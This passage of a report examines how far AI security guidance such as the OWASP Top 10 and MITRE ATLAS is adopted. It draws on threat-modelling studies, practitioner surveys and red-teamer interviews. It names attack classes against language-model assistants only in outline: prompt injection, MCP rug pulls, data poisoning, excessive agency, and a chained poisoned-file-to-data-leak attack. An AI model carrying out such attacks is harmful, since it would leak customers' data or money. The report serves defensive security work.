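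A reasonable test for a new category is whether it leads to a different control. Shen and colleagues nearly apply this test when they group threats by the kind of remedy each needs, and the rug pull clearly passes it. The retailer's lead can apply the same test before reading another taxonomy. The retailer's assistant connects directly to the order database and the payment system, without MCP, so most of the 38 threats would not change its controls. If a developer later proposes a delivery-tracking tool from an outside MCP server, the entries on tool descriptions and rug pulls will be worth an hour's reading before anyone installs it.

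## What studies and surveys show about use in practice

The retailer's lead could hear about the OWASP Top 10, download it, tell a surveyor that the company uses it, and add a control because of it. The company might then have fewer incidents. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because people download documents they never read and adopt frameworks without changing what they do. Surveys have measured stated use and adopted controls, mostly by asking security staff about their own companies. Some also count incidents, but they don't compare companies that use a guide with companies that don't.

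Little data exists on how many people know about the guides or download them. Neither OWASP's LinkedIn membership nor a download count would show how many people have read its list. The closest look at how the guides can help a practitioner comes from one small company in Germany.

### An email system at a small company

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat modelling methods on a real business system. The system reads customers' emails, which often have PDF attachments, checks for duplicates and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It also registers customers and displays dashboards. Three of the researchers work at CREATUM, a German company that presumably supplied the system.

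The researchers drew a diagram of how data moves through the system, with 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external parties. They count three processes that use language models but analyse four: reading PDFs, handling validated emails, preparing customer records and generating reports. Like the retailer's assistant, the system takes in text from outsiders and holds customer data, though it doesn't pay anyone.

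To choose the methods, the researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers. They narrowed these to eight, then picked three.

The AI-as-a-Service framework divides a system into data, model, environment and process, and lists threats to each under STRIDE's six types. ADMIn starts from what an attacker could do to the datasets, the models and the inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds symbols for AI components, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the diagram. It is the only one of the three with a software tool, which suggests threats from sources including MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. A team can therefore use both guides through the tool without opening them.

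### What the methods found and missed

The researchers matched each method's output to OWASP's 2025 list.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | No | No | No |
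| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four of the nine applicable categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of those four. A team that spent weeks applying all three methods would have covered no more categories than with ThreatFinderAI alone.

The study came out in July 2026, shortly before OWASP replaced the 2025 list. The results still apply to the new edition, but the gaps now look worse, because supply chain and excessive agency are both in its top five.

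The tool missed the supply chain even though it is based partly on ATLAS, which has entries on it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods has explicit symbols or threat lists for components such as third-party libraries and container images. If a team can't draw a library on the diagram, the tool probably has nothing to attach the threat to. Much of a guide's content can get lost this way before it reaches the user. A lead who relies on such a tool should also spend a few minutes going through OWASP's ten headings by hand.

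The scores depend on how the researchers matched one vocabulary to another. For example, the AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates outside input to change a model's behaviour. That is close to prompt injection, and a more generous reader might have scored it "Yes" instead of "No". The researchers say they left a category blank whenever the match wasn't clear.

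They also had no independent list of the system's real weaknesses to compare with the results. A "Yes" means a method raised a type of threat, but the attack might still fail. Similarly, a method's failure to identify excessive agency is serious only if the system has permissions it doesn't need, and nobody tested whether it does.

### What the developers wanted

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it found threats they would otherwise have missed. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on all seven. It did especially well on finding AI-specific threats and on the effort needed for regular use. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on several criteria, perhaps because much of it covers attacks on models and the company rents its models from outside.

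The developers considered the findings on prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks the most valuable. One said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, they wanted templates or checklists, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to their ticketing system.

The ticketing request matters more than it may seem, because a ticket usually has an owner and appears in the list of work the developers look at every morning, while a threat in a separate report can go unaddressed for a year. If the retailer's lead writes "restrict order look-ups to the sender's own orders" as a ticket, someone at least has to close it.

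The ratings are weak evidence for choosing a method. The seven developers never applied any of the methods, so their scores for effort are guesses. The report they read also showed how well each method had covered the OWASP list, which could easily have influenced their scores. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues treat the answers as first impressions and caution against generalising from one system. They could learn much more by returning after six months to count how many threats had become tickets and how many of those the developers had fixed.

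### A statistic without a source

Surveys cover many more companies, but in much less detail. The most useful figure here is the share of companies that have connected their AI controls to a published framework. Lee writes in *Own AI Securely with SANS* that a Gartner survey released in March 2025 found that only 27 per cent of chief information security officers had done this. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, repeats the figure as a key finding on its web page for *Own AI Securely* (2025).

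Lee links the figure to a press release of 3 March 2025, which describes six trends and cites one survey of 335 managers of identity systems and another of 162 large enterprises (Gartner, 2025). The release doesn't mention the 27 per cent or any question about AI controls and frameworks. The number may come from a report that Gartner sells to clients, but no public original seems to be available. Without the question and the sample, nobody can tell what "mapped" meant or who answered. The retailer's lead should leave the figure out of any presentation to the board.

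### Following a framework and having the controls

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (August 2026) reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers. It gives a better picture because the same people answered questions about both frameworks and controls. IANS, which sells security research and advice, ran the survey with Artico Search.

| What the organisation has or does | Share |
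|---|---|
| A dedicated AI policy | 66% |
| Aligns with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 61% |
| A formal register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Logs and monitors prompts | 31% |
| Detects or defends against prompt injection | 19% |
| Uses AI-specific red teaming | 16% |
| Filters model outputs | 15% |
| Includes software accounts in access reviews | 14% |

At most 19 of every 61 organisations that say they align with the NIST framework report a defence against prompt injection, even if every organisation with such a defence also aligns with NIST. At least two thirds therefore report none.

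Their answers could still be honest, since a company can follow NIST's framework in good faith without installing a filter. "Aligning" could also describe a project that only recently started.

The list of controls is also weighted towards things a company can buy. If the retailer relied on a read-only mailbox and a refund cap, the lead might still answer "no" on injection defences and output filters. So the surveys could be undercounting the controls that OWASP and David C recommend most. But access reviews that include software accounts, the item closest to limiting an assistant's permissions, have the lowest share in the table, so the undercount probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

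Another survey found a similar gap. In 2025, more than half of organisations said they relied on frameworks such as NIST's or the EU AI Act, but 26 per cent did AI-specific security testing and 22 per cent classified and encrypted their AI data (Campus Technology, *Hybrid and AI Expansion Outpacing Cloud Security*, 2025). The question groups a voluntary framework with a law, which companies may rely on because they have to. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey, and the security company Tenable commissioned it (Tenable, *The State of Cloud and AI Security 2025*, 2025).

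The other survey, of 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026, appeared in a report by Check Point, which sells security products. According to TechInformed, 45 per cent had documented AI security policies but only 14 per cent actively enforced and audited them. Just 17 per cent had broadly deployed controls on running applications, such as checking inputs and authorising the use of tools.

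The organisations behind these surveys all sell products or advice to companies with this problem, so they have some reason to look for it. Still, three different samples gave similar results, and security staff have little to gain from admitting that they lack controls. Many companies therefore probably adopt a policy or framework well before the technical controls. The surveys don't show whether the framework helped the minority that did adopt the controls.

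Zeltser says in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* that existing surveys don't measure which assets organisations protect or who makes the decisions. He and Sounil Yu have started a ten-question survey to find out. It also asks whether controls come from existing tools, specialist vendors, AI providers or the company's own developers. Adding a question about what prompted each control would begin to show whether anyone got the idea from OWASP or MITRE.

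### The answer depends on the question

Surveys from 2026 by IANS, Check Point, ISACA and SANS give very different figures for how many companies have organised their AI governance. ISACA, an association for auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people (ISACA, 2026). Its report, *The AI Security Gap*, found that 38 per cent of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent in 2025. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 practitioners and a separate group of 57 security leaders.

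| Survey | Who answered | What they said their organisation had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | Chief information security officers | A dedicated, stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| Bromiley | Security leaders | A formal AI risk management program | 50% |
| Check Point | Security and IT professionals | Documented AI security policies | 45% |
| ISACA | Digital trust professionals | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
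| Bromiley | Practitioners | A formal AI risk management program | 36% |

A two-page document could count as a dedicated policy but not as a comprehensive one, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Senior people also gave the two highest figures. They may know about documents their staff haven't seen, or they may be describing what they have ordered instead of what exists.

SANS asked, "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?" Among practitioners, 43 per cent said they were in the early stages of developing policies, 11 per cent were considering a program, and 8 per cent said AI risk wasn't a priority for their audit or compliance teams. The share with a formal program had risen only one percentage point since 2025. None of the answers mentions a particular guide, and a company could have a formal program without consulting any OWASP or MITRE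 documents.

Bromiley treats the 14-point gap between leaders and practitioners as a real difference in perception because both groups got the same question. But the two groups may work for different companies, so both could be right about their own employers. With only 57 leaders, chance alone could move the gap by about 14 points in either direction, even if both groups were random samples, so the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

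Bromiley also says some leaders claimed to have a formal program while still in the early stages of writing policy. The published figures don't show that anyone gave both answers, because the two shares, 50 and 44 per cent, add up to less than 100.

One SANS result comes close to measuring awareness. When asked about problems with governance, 54 per cent of practitioners said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, compared with 52 per cent a year earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix between the two surveys. Practitioners may not have heard of the Matrix, or they may think it is too new to be "established". A survey could distinguish between these explanations by listing documents and asking people which they had heard of, which they had opened, and which they had used in the past year. Including an invented title would show how many people claimed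 to know a document that doesn't exist.

The SANS survey covers only organisations that are adopting AI or plan to, and SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Zenity.

### Why guidance gets stuck

Surveys can show that policies are more common than controls, but they give little information about why. Interviews with red teamers suggest a few reasons, although most of those interviewed test for harmful content, not for stolen data or unauthorised refunds.

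Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China. One of them worked at a large social media company whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. Each of the team's four members checked a different set of assigned keywords. They met to coordinate, but they discussed only the keywords and had no broader goal. A list like this makes the work easy to divide and report, but it leaves no one responsible for checking harms that aren't on it.

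Security teams could use the OWASP Top 10 in the same way. If the retailer gave each of five testers two categories, they might never examine an attack that starts with a poisoned file, exploits an excessive permission and ends in a data leak. The lead could avoid this by assigning at least one tester to follow a complete attack.

Management can also hinder red teaming. A red teamer at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that leaders had angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks because "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win". A better taxonomy wouldn't have prevented that. The red teams also tended to start work just before a product's release, when any serious finding would delay the launch.

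Most of the red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they found poorly suited to their work. The German developers viewed ThreatFinderAI more favourably, perhaps because they had only read about it. The tools also differ, since ThreatFinderAI analyses a design and red-teaming tools attack a running model.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design or evaluate the sets of hostile prompts used in testing. The categories these practitioners choose determine which harms a test can detect. The study found that their ideas of risk often left out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a set of prompts sorted by harm might include a hundred requests for dangerous instructions but no message from a customer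 who has already claimed three refunds this month.

Some evidence on how people use guides comes from a neighbouring field. Ren and colleagues cite research by Yildirim and colleagues in which practitioners used a guidebook for designing AI products to make design decisions, educate colleagues and work with other teams. The same paper cites a study by Deng and colleagues in which practitioners struggled to apply general-purpose fairness toolkits to their own projects. Security guides may well have similar uses and problems. If so, a survey of adopted controls would miss some of their value, such as helping a lead use OWASP's email example to convince the sales department that refunds need a cap.

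### Whether guidance reduces incidents

Some surveys have found that companies with more mature governance do better, though rarely in the sense of having fewer incidents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) describes a summer 2025 survey of 300 IT and security professionals. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46 per cent reported early adoption of agents, compared with 25 per cent of those with partial guidelines and 12 per cent of those still writing policies. Those with comprehensive policies were also more likely to have tried AI for security work.

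A large company can afford both a policy team and an agent project, so one needn't have caused the other. It is also debatable whether adopting agents early is good for security, because it exposes a company to their risks sooner.

In the IANS survey, security chiefs with mature AI security programs rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with low-maturity programs rated it at 7.8, according to Security Today (2026). These ratings are the opinions of the people responsible for reducing the risk. The mature programs may have made their companies safer, but some of the chiefs may also be more confident in general and so rate both their program and their safety highly.

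In a separate survey of 302 security leaders between March and May 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 32 per cent had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. This fits the explanation that prompt injection is rare in OWASP's incident record because public databases miss many of these attacks. But some of the attacks reported in the survey may have failed, and failed attacks are less likely to end up in a database.

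TechInformed reports that 54 per cent of organisations in Check Point's survey had confirmed at least one AI-related security incident. Another 24 per cent suspected an incident but lacked the data to confirm it. The confirmed incidents included staff using AI without authorisation and the use of AI-generated content in phishing or deepfakes. Limiting the refund assistant's permissions would not prevent either of these.

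That last group shows why incident counts are a poor way to judge a guide. Suppose the retailer follows OWASP's advice, starts logging what its assistant does and finds three attempted refund frauds. If a competitor finds none because it keeps no logs, the more careful company would look less safe in a survey.

A fairer test would measure whether attacks succeed. Researchers could recruit forty small companies that are about to launch an assistant and randomly give half of them a guide, with the templates and ticketing link that the German developers asked for. Six months later, the same outside testers would attack all forty assistants without knowing which companies had received the guide, and record how much data or money they could take. The researchers would also ask each company which documents it had used, because some companies that weren't given the guide would have found the OWASP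 list themselves.
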